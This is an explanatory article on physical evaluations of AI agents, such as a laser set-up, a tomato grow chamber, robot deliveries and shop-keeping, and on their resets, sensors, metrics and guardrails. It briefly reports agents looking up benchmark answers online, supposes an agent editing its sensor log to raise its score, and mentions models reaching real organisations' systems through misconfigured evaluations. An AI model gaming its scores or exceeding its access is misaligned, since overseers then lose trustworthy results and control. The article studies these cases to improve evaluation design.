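# Physical evaluations of AI agents

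## What a physical evaluation is and how it differs from a screen-based benchmark

A physical evaluation is a test in which an AI agent's actions change a limited part of the real world and the score depends on the result. The agent may steer a robot through an office, water a plant, set the current through a laser or run a small shop. Most tests of AI agents are instead screen-based benchmarks, in which the tasks, actions and scoring all take place in software. For example, an agent repairs a faulty program, and automatic checks run the repaired version and count the failures.

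In both physical evaluations and screen-based benchmarks, an agent is an AI model that chooses actions in a loop, sees their results and continues towards a goal. The term has never had a precise boundary. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues note in *AI Agents That Matter* that even a thermostat counts as an agent under the traditional definition, since it perceives its surroundings and acts on them. They prefer to treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent when its surroundings are more complex, when it needs less supervision, and when the model, rather than a fixed program, decides more of what happens next. The thermostat is a useful comparison when a language model (a model such as Claude or GPT-5, which takes in and produces text) controls a greenhouse heater, because a thermostat could do part of that job too.

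A language model on its own only produces output. The harness is the software around it that supplies the prompt, tools and memory, controls when the model runs, and turns its replies into commands. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "agent harness" and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks, records every step and grades the outcome. Other researchers call the agent harness a scaffold. An evaluation score describes the model and its agent harness together.

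A run is one attempt at a task, from a set starting state to a score. (Anthropic's guide uses the term "trial", and roboticists mostly write "rollout" or "episode".) A reset returns the environment to its starting state before the next run. A run is scored on its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end, regardless of what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In a physical evaluation, the outcome is the state of real objects, which may be on a shelf, in a flowerpot or inside a closed drawer, and someone has to find a way to check it.

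Researchers limit the physical space of such a test, the agent's actions, the duration and the possible loss. In *ScaleEvals*, a study of robot arms at the chip maker NVIDIA, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) put up acrylic barriers to keep objects within the robot's reach. *I gave Claude a laser* illustrates the other three limits. In it, an experimental physicist connects Claude to a power supply, a laser diode and a light meter. Claude can act only through a short list of commands, such as setting a current between 0 and 5 amperes. Each run stops after at most 50 steps. The diodes came in a pack of ten for $7, so a burnt-out one costs 70 cents.

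Limits like these can be very loose. The diode began to lase at roughly 12 milliamperes, but the permitted range extended to about four hundred times that current, and in one run Claude raised the setting all the way to 5 amperes. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of staff programmed robot dogs, one of them with Claude's help. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. In practice, the event's organiser limited where the robot could go, by grabbing it and switching it off.

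### Three routes to the physical world

An agent can act on the world through people who carry out its requests. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs (a company that builds tests for AI agents) had a Claude-based agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the agent managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers over several weeks. People did the physical work, and Anthropic later described the agent's contact with the world as "mediated by human labor". This arrangement gives the agent a huge range of actions, since a person can do nearly anything that a message can ask for. It also makes the agent's score harder to interpret, because a helper who quietly corrects a silly order improves the agent's result.

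Fixed actuators, which are devices such as motors, pumps and lamps that turn commands into physical effects, give an agent a narrower way to act on the world. Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, put Claude in charge of a tomato plant named Sol. *Claude is growing a tomato plant* describes how Claude wakes about every half hour, checks temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture, and decides when to turn on the grow light, heat mat, fan or water pump. It also watches the plant through a camera. The plant was still growing after more than 100 days, according to HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement*. The agent's action space, the full set of actions it can take, is a handful of switches. With so few actions, the record of a run is easy to follow, but it is hard to tell a clever controller from a simple timer.

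The remaining route is a mobile robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) gave language models control of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The model picks one action at a time: drive a certain distance, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on the map, or send a message. The score now also depends on seeing and steering, so a robot may end up in the wrong place because the model planned badly, misread the map or misjudged a turn. This route also needs people, since the robot has no arm and someone has to lift the butter from its tray.

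Tabletop robot arms share features with both pumps and mobile robots, and much of what researchers have measured about the labour of physical runs comes from studies of these arms. The studies usually test a robot policy, a trained program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Butter-Bench tests a language model with tools instead, but setting up and scoring a run involves much the same work.

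### Point by point

| | Screen-based benchmark | Physical evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Software restores a stored starting state | A person or a robot puts things back, approximately; a plant or a shop has no reset |
| Speed | Many runs at once | One run at a time per set-up, at the pace of motors, plants or customers |
| Cost per run | Mostly computing | Computing, equipment, wear and staff time |
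| Reversibility | Deleting the test copy undoes most mistakes | Collisions and spoiled goods stay |
| Hidden state | The grader can inspect files and databases | Sensors miss what lies behind or inside things |
| Noise | The model's choices vary between runs | The same, plus sensors, batteries, lighting and people |
| Who determines success | Usually an automatic check | A person, an instrument or a model that watches video |
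| Repetition by others | Needs the code, the model and a budget | Needs similar hardware and a similar room as well |

Much of the difficulty with physical evaluations comes from resetting the scene between runs. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Rollout to Reset* that a simulator restores a common range of starting states before every run, whereas a human operator puts the objects back by judgement. The robot's starting states are therefore left unspecified, and results reproduce poorly between laboratories.

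*AutoEval* (2025) describes a loop that automates most of this work. The robot attempts the task, a trained classifier labels the attempt a success or a failure, and a second robot policy resets the scene. The system calls a person only if the reset fails or the robot needs help. This suits short tasks, but a long task can fail at any step, and each failure leaves the scene in a different state. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a system that plans each reset from a library of small skills, such as closing a drawer or putting a lemon back on its plate. It restored the scene in 76% of episodes on four long tasks, compared with 52% for a reset policy of the AutoEval type. This is still far less reliable than resetting a simulator, which takes no effort.

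Sandhu and colleagues do not reset the scene between runs. Their software writes a new task to fit whatever scene the previous run left behind. This gives up control over the starting state, and they present the method as a complement to controlled tests.

Mistakes also last longer outside software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight, which would be a serious failure for a real customer but had no consequences in the benchmark. In the butter test, a model trying to warn people about some stairs drove closer to photograph them and went over the edge. Sharrock and colleagues write that the consequences of dangerous physical actions are "difficult to sandbox away". An office has no equivalent of a sandbox, which is a sealed-off copy of a computer system where an agent can do no outside harm.

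Parts of the physical state can be hidden from both the grader and the agent. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a lemon that may or may not be inside a closed drawer, which no camera can show after the run, wherever it is placed. Their system therefore tracks every object while the robot works and keeps the last valid sighting. In one run of the laser experiment, the agent, Claude, set the diode's voltage too low, and from then on the power supply could not deliver the current Claude requested. Claude raised the current setting for all 50 steps, but the light was as faint at 140 milliamperes as at 10, and Claude never found out why. Reading back the actual current, which the instrument could report, would have shown the mismatch.

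That task also shows how noisy the results can be. The physicist's software switched the output off and set voltage and current to zero before each run, which is about as clean a reset as a physical test can have. Yet of three runs with the same instruction to find the diode's threshold, one gave no answer, one gave 12 milliamperes and one gave 18 to 20. Most of that spread came from Claude's first choice of voltage, so it would have appeared in a good simulation too. Instrument noise added to it. On another task, Claude spent three minutes, twice as long as in its other runs, attempting adjustments smaller than the light meter could resolve.

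Someone or something then has to decide whether a run succeeded. A program can check code quickly, with the same result each time. For robots, researchers have relied on human graders, but Sandhu and colleagues tried using a model to answer yes-or-no questions about video of the run, such as whether the robot grasped the marker. Its answers matched those of human graders on 90.7% of 1,454 judgements. Its errors were more often false successes, in cases where depth, a blocked view or uncertain contact made the video ambiguous. For a business, the score can be its bank balance, which is easy to read but depends on the customers as well as the agent.

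Software tests have faults too. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online, and found that some companies replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. *AI Agents That Matter* reports pervasive problems in reproducing results on two well-known benchmarks, WebArena and HumanEval. Physical tests share these faults because they use the same models, and they also have others of their own.

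### The difference in scale

Because its benchmarks run in software, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* could spread its tests over hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers that share real hardware), which cut the time from weeks to hours. It ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. The computing cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 a run. One model's pass through a benchmark cost from $13 for the cheapest to more than $450 for the most expensive, and the study skipped one combination that was expected to cost about $20,000. The $40,000 doesn't include engineering. Before the project built its shared software, a single benchmark could take a person a week to set up.

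Butter-Bench tested 6 models on 6 tasks, with 5 runs of each task per model. That makes 180 model runs, fewer than a hundredth of the leaderboard's total. With only five runs per task, one lucky or unlucky run changes a model's score on that task by 20 percentage points.

Physical tests stay small because each run takes time and human work. Sandhu and colleagues measured 14.8 runs an hour at one robot station with manual resets, and 4 hours of active human work for every 100 runs. At that pace, 21,730 runs would occupy the station for nearly 1,470 hours, or more than 180 eight-hour days, and require about 870 hours of active work. Tabletop tasks are short, at about four minutes a run including the reset, while a single run with the tomato plant took more than 100 days.

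Automation is narrowing the gap for robot arms. Using an automatic grader and no resets, the same researchers collected more than 3,000 physical runs, reaching 23.0 runs an hour and cutting human work to 5 minutes per 100 runs. Automation reduced labour more than it increased speed, which rose by little more than half because the arm still has to move.

### Why run them at all

One argument is that benchmarks become less informative over time. Anthropic notes in its guide that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 40% to above 80% in a single year. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues think this is inherent in the method, because a task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. The founders of Andon Labs, in an interview on the podcast Latent Space's *Reality*, add that near the top of a scale, the difference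 between 92 and 93 reflects flaws in the test more than skill. They like scores measured in money because a business can always earn more.

That is a good argument for open-ended tests, but it supports physical tests less strongly, because Andon Labs' own Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine business, is also scored in money and runs entirely on a computer.

The claim about abilities is more relevant to the physical part. Sharrock and colleagues say they want to measure practical intelligence, the ability to cope with messy real situations. They argue that simulations don't reliably predict that mess and don't capture social interaction. In 2025, the best model completed 40% of the butter runs, while people averaged 95%. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) asks whether language models' strengths carry over to robotics, which requires both logic and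 a precise grasp of three-dimensional space.

Advocates also want physical evaluations to give early warning. Sharrock and colleagues reason that a model with a perfect score on Butter-Bench could get around most buildings, and that people should know in advance that such models are coming. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* applies the idea to a drone that has to find and follow a person in an office. The researchers split the job into five parts and tested 15 models, and newer models generally got further on every part. The best, Claude Fable 5, fell short only at building a map of the rooms, and on the real drone it flew at a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. But the trend came from software copies of the five parts, which could be run many times, and the real flight served as a check on them.

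The standard objection to physical evaluations is that a few uncontrolled runs prove little. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues favour real-world tests but acknowledge that each has a sample size of one and cannot be repeated exactly, that human help makes the result harder to interpret, and that the variation between runs may exceed the difference between two agents. They conclude that such tests cannot rank models. Anthropic likewise says that Project Fetch was a single experiment with two teams.

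Their answer is that a single success can still show that something is possible, which is what an early warning needs. This holds if the success came from the agent's ability, which can be hard to establish in a physical test. Sharrock and colleagues attributed one model's best result on a route-planning task to luck, because the robot had drifted round a corner after repeated failed attempts. A first success is also weak evidence of reliability. In the drone simulations, the models' average runs trailed their best runs by about six months of progress. HortiDaily mentions no second tomato plant run on a timer for comparison, so Sol's 100 days show that a plant can live under Claude's control, but not how much Claude contributed to its health.

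## The parts of a physical evaluation: environment, actions, sensors, metrics and guardrails

In any physical evaluation, as with Sol, it can be hard to tell how much the agent contributed to the result. To deal with this, a designer needs to know which parts of the test could have produced the result. The five parts are the environment, the agent's actions, the sensors, the metrics and the guardrails. A guardrail is a limit on the agent's actions that the agent cannot change, such as a spending cap or a cut-off switch.

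The following invented example illustrates all five parts, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A sealed grow chamber holds one young tomato plant in a 10-litre pot, with a lamp, a fan, a water pump, a camera and a soil-moisture probe. A language model runs the chamber, and its harness calls it every 30 minutes for 60 days, which makes 48 decisions a day and 2,880 in total. The goal is to grow 500 grams of ripe fruit.

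### The loop

Each wake-up, numbered t, goes through the same steps.

1. The chamber has a true state, s(t), which includes the wetness of the soil at every depth and the condition of the roots. Most of it is hidden.
2. The agent receives an observation, o(t), which is a partial and noisy reading of s(t).
3. The agent proposes an action, a(t), such as "pump 200 ml", on the basis of o(t) and its own notes.
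4. The guardrail passes the proposal, alters it or blocks it. The result is the executed action, u(t).
5. The chamber moves to a new state, s(t+1).

In plain notation:

- o(t) = sensors(s(t)) + error
- a(t) = agent(o(t), notes)
- u(t) = guardrail(a(t), m(t))
- s(t+1) = chamber(s(t), u(t), d(t))

Here m(t) is what the guardrail itself measures, such as the water pumped so far that day, and d(t) covers outside disturbances, such as a heatwave or a person opening the door.

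The distinction between a proposed and an executed action is standard in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe two places for a guardrail, which they call a shield. It can sit in front of the agent and supply a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit behind the agent and replace only the unsafe actions. In the second position, the agent needs no information about the shield. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shield as a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, with a default action for states where no action is safe. Under that definition the shield receives the true state, s(t), whereas a guardrail on a real pump has only its own readings, m(t), which can be wrong too.

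The model acts only in step 3. The hardware determines how much water a command delivers, and helpers act through d(t). The score therefore depends on the guardrails, hardware and helpers as well as on the model and its harness. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic judged that many of its shop agent's mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark that changes the scene while a robot policy is working, cautions that its ranking does not identify which design made one policy more robust than another, because the policies differ in training, size and action interface all at once. An evaluator can attribute a difference between two scores to the model only if everything else in the loop stays the same.

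### Environment

The evaluator chooses what to hold fixed, what to let vary, and how to restore the starting state. In the chamber, the plant's variety and age, the soil mix, the pot and the lamp can all stay fixed, but the plant itself cannot. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) tested controllers in a real greenhouse of 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres and treated the live plant inside as a natural source of uncertainty, because its slow responses change the air around it. The plant makes the test more realistic, but it also means conditions in two chambers with identical settings will diverge.

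Sandhu and colleagues gave every robot policy the same starting scene and time budget, but deliberately let the background above the cubicle dividers change to represent the variety of real rooms. Unplanned variation is a bigger problem. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report that a policy folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts, but in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions after the laboratory was reorganised. They could tell that something in the room had changed only because they had kept those positions the same. They recommend matching each scene to a stored image, and alternating the policies within one session so that light and other conditions affect them all alike. The person scoring should not know which policy is running.

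Agents can't be alternated within a session when each run takes 60 days. One chamber completes about six runs a year, so agents tested one after another would face different seasons and an ageing lamp. It would be better to run two chambers side by side, with cuttings from the same parent plant, and swap the agents between chambers for the next pair of runs. Each reset would then include a new cutting, fresh soil and a recalibrated probe. The agent's notebook would also be emptied so that it doesn't start the next run with 60 days of experience. Sharrock and colleagues cleared the model's context between tasks in the butter test for the same reason.

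Equipment also changes during a test. *AutoEval* evaluated one policy nine times, with 50 attempts each time, over about 11 hours. Scores held steady for roughly eight hours and then fell. The researchers attribute the drop to overheating motors and now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

An evaluator may want to disturb the environment, for example by warming the room by five degrees on day 20. *LIBERO-MAX* can isolate the effect of such an event because a simulator can continue the same half-finished run with and without it. The chamber's evaluator can't copy a half-grown tomato plant, so they can only schedule the same disturbance for every agent and accept that the plants will differ by then.

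### Actions

The form of the commands determines which ability the test measures. If the pump accepts "200 ml", the agent has to work out how much water the plant needs. If it accepts "run for 20 seconds", the agent also has to know the flow rate. If it accepts "keep soil moisture at 30%", a control program does the watering and the agent only chooses the moisture level. All three versions could produce the same harvest, even though the agent contributes much more in some than in others.

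How often the agent may act matters as much. Soil dries over hours, so a wake-up every 30 minutes is frequent enough for watering, but air temperature can change much faster. The greenhouse in *Large Language Models for Control* holds 0.15 cubic metres of air and its fans move up to 68 cubic metres an hour, so at full power they could replace all the air in about eight seconds. An agent that can only switch such fans on or off every half-hour cannot hold a steady temperature with them. The designer can add a command such as "run for ten seconds in every minute", or leave the fans to a thermostat. If a thermostat controls them, the steady temperature is no longer the agent's achievement.

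The model's thinking time is also part of the test. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) had language models set the power of two small heaters. In the emulated version, the researchers paused the process for a fixed planning interval of 30 seconds to allow for the model's delay. Physical heaters keep heating or cooling while the model works, so a slow model does worse on real hardware even if it makes the same choices.

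A limit on actions can prevent a test from measuring other abilities. Sharrock and colleagues first designed the butter test as one long delivery in which the robot could travel no more than 4 metres per command. The models failed to split long routes into short legs, so the researchers could not measure how well the models handled the later stages. The researchers then dropped the limit from every task except one that specifically tested route planning.

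The harness also needs rules for unclear replies. *SlowLab* (2026), a simulated greenhouse in which an agent plans experiments, requires every reply to be a single structured object containing either one action or one request for analysis. Analysis covers only data the agent already has and takes no simulated time. With a rule like this, each line of the log corresponds to one decision. The chamber would also need a rule for malformed replies, because leaving the pump off and repeating the last command can produce very different plants. If 1% of replies were malformed, that rule would apply 29 times in a run.

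### Sensors

Different kinds of sensor error need different remedies. Noise scatters readings around the true value, and averaging reduces it. If single readings of soil moisture scatter by 3 percentage points, the average of nine independent readings scatters by 1, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Drift is a slow shift in one direction, which averaging does not correct. A failed sensor may return nothing, or it may keep returning the same plausible number, which is harder to notice.

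A working soil probe can still give misleading readings. Harvst, a maker of garden-watering kits, explains in *Soil moisture sensing* that its probe detects how the soil affects a small electric field. Soil type, compaction and any fertiliser all change the reading, so the company asks owners to test the probe on a wet and a dry sample of their own soil. A reading of 30 may therefore indicate different moisture levels in different chambers.

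Some sensors fail when they matter most. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, its dose sensors could not handle the intense beam and indicated a low dose. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that a hospital physicist in Tyler, Texas, reproduced the fault and measured about 804 rads. He then realised that his own instrument had saturated (reached the top of its range), adjusted it, and found a dose of more than 4,000 rads. The manufacturer measured 25,000.

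For these reasons, the score should come from an instrument that the agent neither relies on nor controls. Suppose the chamber's score were the share of time the soil probe reads in the healthy range. A dead plant would then get a perfect score if the probe were stuck at a healthy value. An agent could also keep the soil moist around the probe and never find out that the other side of the pot had dried out. If the agent could edit the sensor log, it could change its score without touching the plant.

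Weighing the ripe fruit on a scale outside the chamber avoids all of this, but it gives only one number, after 60 days. A scale under the pot, hidden from the agent, would give a running measure, although its readings would combine the weight of the water with plant growth. A water-level sensor in the tank can provide another check. The miniature greenhouse in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) has one. If an agent orders 200 ml and the level doesn't fall, the water never left the tank.

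A separate scoring instrument can make errors of its own. *AutoEval* reports that its classifier wrongly counted three of 50 attempts at putting a toy eggplant into a sink as successes, in cases where the reset had failed. Evaluators who use an automatic grader should compare a sample of its judgments with a person's.

### Metrics

The simplest metric is the success rate, the share of runs that meet a stated criterion, and it depends on how that criterion is worded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup above the table, put it down and tip it over. Two of the three observers called this a failure and the third a success. They advise writing detailed criteria in advance and having someone other than the author apply them, because that exposes ambiguities. In the chamber, "a healthy plant" is too vague to use as a criterion, but "at least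 500 grams of ripe fruit by noon on day 60" is specific enough.

A success rate also leaves out how far each failed attempt got. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that completed a pancake task in 4 of 23 attempts. Their record of the separate steps shows that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but then usually failed to lift it. Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their pass-or-fail scoring. When the robot had to find the bag containing butter, Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right one, moved for a better look, lost its bearings and gave no answer. It scored the same as a model that confidently named the wrong bag. Graded progress is more important in the chamber than in a tabletop test, because one run there takes two months and a pass or fail alone would provide very little information for that time.

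Rules can have grades too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. The rule "the air always stays below 35 °C" is either true or false for a given run, but it also has a margin:

margin = the smallest value of 35 − T(t) over the whole run

where T(t) is the temperature at time t. If the hottest moment was 33 °C, the margin is +2, and if it was 38 °C, the margin is −3. Two agents can both obey the rule while one of them comes within a fifth of a degree of breaking it.

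An evaluation should record time, cost and harm separately. The chamber's run has a fixed length, so the useful time to measure is how long the agent takes to respond to a fault. Cost includes running the model, which for 2,880 wake-ups is $28.80 at one cent each or $288 at ten cents each. Harm is easily left out of the results. When a hard contact with the scene stops a robot's motors, *AutoEval* restarts them, repeats the attempt and reports results only for attempts without a motor failure. This is sensible for measuring skill apart from hardware trouble, but it gives another try to a policy that slams into the sink. The system's reports list the motor resets, which readers should check alongside the success rate.

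People often want a single number. One possible score for the chamber is

Score = Y − 0.5C − 2D − wN

Y is the harvest as a percentage of the target, C is the cost in dollars, D is the number of days on which the guardrail altered or blocked at least one action, and N is the number of human interventions. The weight w is the number of points each intervention costs. Two invented agents might finish like this:

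| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, % of target (Y) | 90 | 76 |
| Cost in dollars (C) | 40 | 32 |
| Days with an altered or blocked action (D) | 2 | 1 |
| Interventions (N) | 6 | 1 |
| Score if w = 1 | 60 | 57 |
| Score if w = 2 | 54 | 56 |

On the same results, Agent A leads when each intervention deducts one point, and Agent B leads when it deducts two. The ranking reverses at w = 1.6. The right weight depends on how the agent will be used, so no experiment can determine it. Six visits might matter little in a laboratory with staff next door, but an unstaffed research station could not provide them. The evaluator should fix the weights before the runs begin and publish the separate figures so that readers can apply their own weights.

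### Logging interventions

Two honest observers could easily count N differently, even though it looks like the simplest number in the formula. An intervention is any human act during a run that changes what the agent does or what its actions lead to. The chamber's staff would need rules to apply that definition consistently.

- Each entry records the time, the person, the act, the reason for it, and whether the agent asked for it.
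- Work that the agent ordered goes in a separate column from rescues. In *Project Vend*, the agent could pay Andon Labs by the hour for physical work such as restocking, but could ask its staff questions for free. Under those terms a shop's balance reflects the labour but not the advice.
- Answers count as well as physical acts. In the longest butter task, Sharrock and colleagues capped the clarifying questions they would answer at ten.
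- A restart by a person is an intervention. A restart by a separate recovery program, such as the one that Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026) mentions, is part of the harness.
- The log states how much work the count refers to. *AutoEval* needed three interventions in 24 hours, during which the robot made about 850 attempts.

*Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, explains that operators step in before a mistake becomes irrecoverable, so they interrupt some attempts that would have succeeded. Counting every correction as a failure would therefore inflate the failure rate, while counting corrected attempts as successes would credit the robot with the operator's work. *Mulligan* avoids both problems by evaluating the robot separately from the correction sessions. The chamber has no separate session, so its evaluator should decide in advance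 when staff may step in, for example only if water reaches the electrical equipment.

### Guardrails

Suppose that at midnight on day 51 the soil probe sticks at "dry". The agent then orders 200 ml at every wake-up, or 9.6 litres a day. A guardrail that limits the pump to 2 litres per calendar day stops the watering after ten orders.

| Time | Probe | Ordered | Delivered | Total that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
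| 00:00 | dry | 200 ml | 200 ml | 200 ml |
| 00:30 | dry | 200 ml | 200 ml | 400 ml |
| 04:30 | dry | 200 ml | 200 ml | 2,000 ml |
| 05:00 | dry | 200 ml | blocked | 2,000 ml |
| 23:30 | dry | 200 ml | blocked | 2,000 ml |

The cap on water saves the plant. *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, an unofficial web page about the real experiment, says a large tomato plant in fruit uses 1,200 to 2,200 ml a day. Watering at nearly five times the cap would have left the roots standing in water, without air. With the cap in place, the harvest hardly suffers, so an evaluator who looks only at the fruit would conclude that the agent is competent.

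The agent has overlooked a broken sensor for ten days, although it had the evidence to notice. Each 200 ml of water should raise the moisture of a 10-litre pot by about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to be hidden by noise in a single reading. Ten waterings should raise it by up to 20 points, minus what the plant absorbs and what drains out, yet the reading has not moved. The camera also shows wet soil. With a second probe, like the one in *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, the two readings would have differed within hours.

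The score reflects this only if the evaluator logs the cap's activations and includes D, the number of days on which the guardrail acted. Otherwise, the test rewards an agent that misses the fault. Suppose this agent reaches 88% of the target harvest at a cost of $38, with no interventions. If the evaluator leaves D out of the formula and sets w at 1, the agent scores 69, ahead of Agent A (64) and Agent B (59). With D included, its ten days of blocked orders lower its score to 49, behind Agent A (60) and Agent B (57). An agent that spotted the fault on the first day and asked someone to replace the probe would have D = 1 and N = 1, and would score 66.

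Alshiekh and colleagues faced a related choice in training. When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the learning program can receive either a penalty for its proposal or the reward that the replacement earned. If it receives the reward, proposing unsafe actions can become part of its best strategy, because the shield always corrects them. This does no harm as long as the shield stays in place.

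If an agent orders 200 ml of water at every wake-up and reaches a 2-litre cap each day, the cap determines how much water is delivered. A one-line program could do the same. Running that program under the same guardrails provides a useful baseline, and only what the agent achieves beyond it can count as evidence of skill.

A guardrail can hide a fault in the system it protects. Leveson and Turner describe an example in the Therac-20, an older machine that shared software with the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, and had done so ever since the centre acquired it. Nobody recognised the trips as evidence of a software fault until after the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, when the physicist Frank Borger traced them to a bug that both machines shared. The bug was only a nuisance on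 the Therac-20, where independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on, but it killed people on the Therac-25, which relied largely on software for that protection.

The chamber's log should therefore contain, for each wake-up, the observation, the proposed action, the executed action, and the rule that caused any difference between them. It should also record what the agent learned about the block. A harness can legitimately report the block to the agent or not, but the two designs test different things. If the harness returns "daily limit reached", the agent has a strong hint that something is wrong. If it returns nothing, the agent's notes will show 9.6 litres delivered when the plant received 2, and the agent will plan from a false history.

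Guardrails can also give an agent a lower score than it deserves. A 2-litre cap would have blocked part of the 2,200 ml that Sol reportedly used on its last day. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* notes that a faulty shield can discard the best action even though it is safe, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that an over-restrictive shield can keep a learning agent from finding its best strategy. How much a shield blocks depends partly on its settings. In one simulated world in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and the chosen risk threshold determines how far from the lava the agent must stay. Scores obtained under different thresholds are hard to compare.

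The way a guardrail corrects an action also affects what gets recorded. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares three methods. Suppose the agent orders 500 ml of water when 300 ml of the day's allowance is left. Action masking would have limited the agent's options to 300 ml or less. Action projection reduces the order to 300 ml, the nearest permitted amount. Action replacement substitutes some other safe action, such as giving no water. On the study's two benchmarks, projection intervened more often than replacement. A count of guardrail activations therefore needs a description of the guardrail. With masking, there may be nothing to count because the agent cannot propose the forbidden action.

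### Testing the boundary

The designers of a physical test have to try out each limit before they rely on it, because a daily cap in a settings file does not guarantee that a pump will stop. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach the systems of real organisations. Designers can make the same kind of mistake with a pump, a door or a payment card.

An instruction in the prompt is not a boundary, because it depends on the model to carry it out. Once Sharrock and colleagues told the model that it was controlling a wheeled robot, it began to avoid stairs. But models often failed to tell stairs from ramps, so they could not reliably follow an instruction to avoid stairs. The email tool in *Project Vend* is a better example of a boundary because it could not send real emails, whatever the agent wrote.

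Even a carefully derived limit depends on assumptions about the equipment. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet can add 2 litres a second, with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. A rule that closes the valve at 100 litres would act too late, so their shield forbids opening it above 93. They can prove that the tank will never overflow as long as it behaves like their model, but the proof does not cover a real valve that sticks open.

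Before the plant goes into the chamber, the evaluator can test the cap by running the pump into a measuring jug. Ordering eleven waterings shows whether the cap blocks the last one, and the jug shows whether the first ten delivered 2 litres. They may deliver more, because water can keep siphoning through the tube after the pump stops. A single order for 5 litres tests whether the cap limits volume or only the number of orders. Restarting the computer after the fifth watering shows whether the count is saved. If the program keeps it only in temporary memory, each restart allows another 2 litres. Because the count resets at midnight, an agent that begins at 19:00 can order ten waterings by 23:30 and ten more between midnight and 04:30, which puts 4 litres into the pot in nine and a half hours without breaking the rule. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this.

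Tests like these have to resemble real use. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 could not reproduce the Tyler fault until the hospital's physicist explained that it occurred only when the operator entered the data very quickly. Someone who checks the chamber's cap by typing one order at a time could miss a fault that appears only when a harness sends two orders at once. The evaluator should run the test through the agent's own harness and repeat it after every software update.

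## Repeated trials on real robots, and how many runs a result needs

Running a physical evaluation only once can produce a weak result, even if the metric is sound and the guardrails are well tested. Much of the public evidence about robots consists of videos of a single run in which a robot does something that robots could not do before.

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson announced a contest in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, to be judged on videos of robots doing household tasks. He set 15 tasks in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold level. The tasks included getting through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Each medal would go to the first team to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously, taking at most ten times as long as Holson did. He expected it to be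 a year or more before a robot could do the hardest tasks.

Three months later, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had done 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also shows robots doing 11 tasks but doesn't count the orange, because the robot peeled it with a tool, which the rules forbid. Holson's follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, also lists the original key task, in which the key is dropped into the robot's hand, as unclaimed. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table.

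A single success shows that a task is possible and can overturn a belief about what robots need. Holson told Scientific American that he had thought turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone.

The video doesn't show the success rate. Uncut footage rules out splicing several attempts together, but the team may still have discarded failed attempts. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Physical Intelligence also reported an average success rate of 52% across its tasks and average progress of 72%, which the contest didn't require. But it didn't report the number of attempts, so readers can't work out how precise the 52% is. An average can also combine a task that nearly always works with one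 that rarely does.

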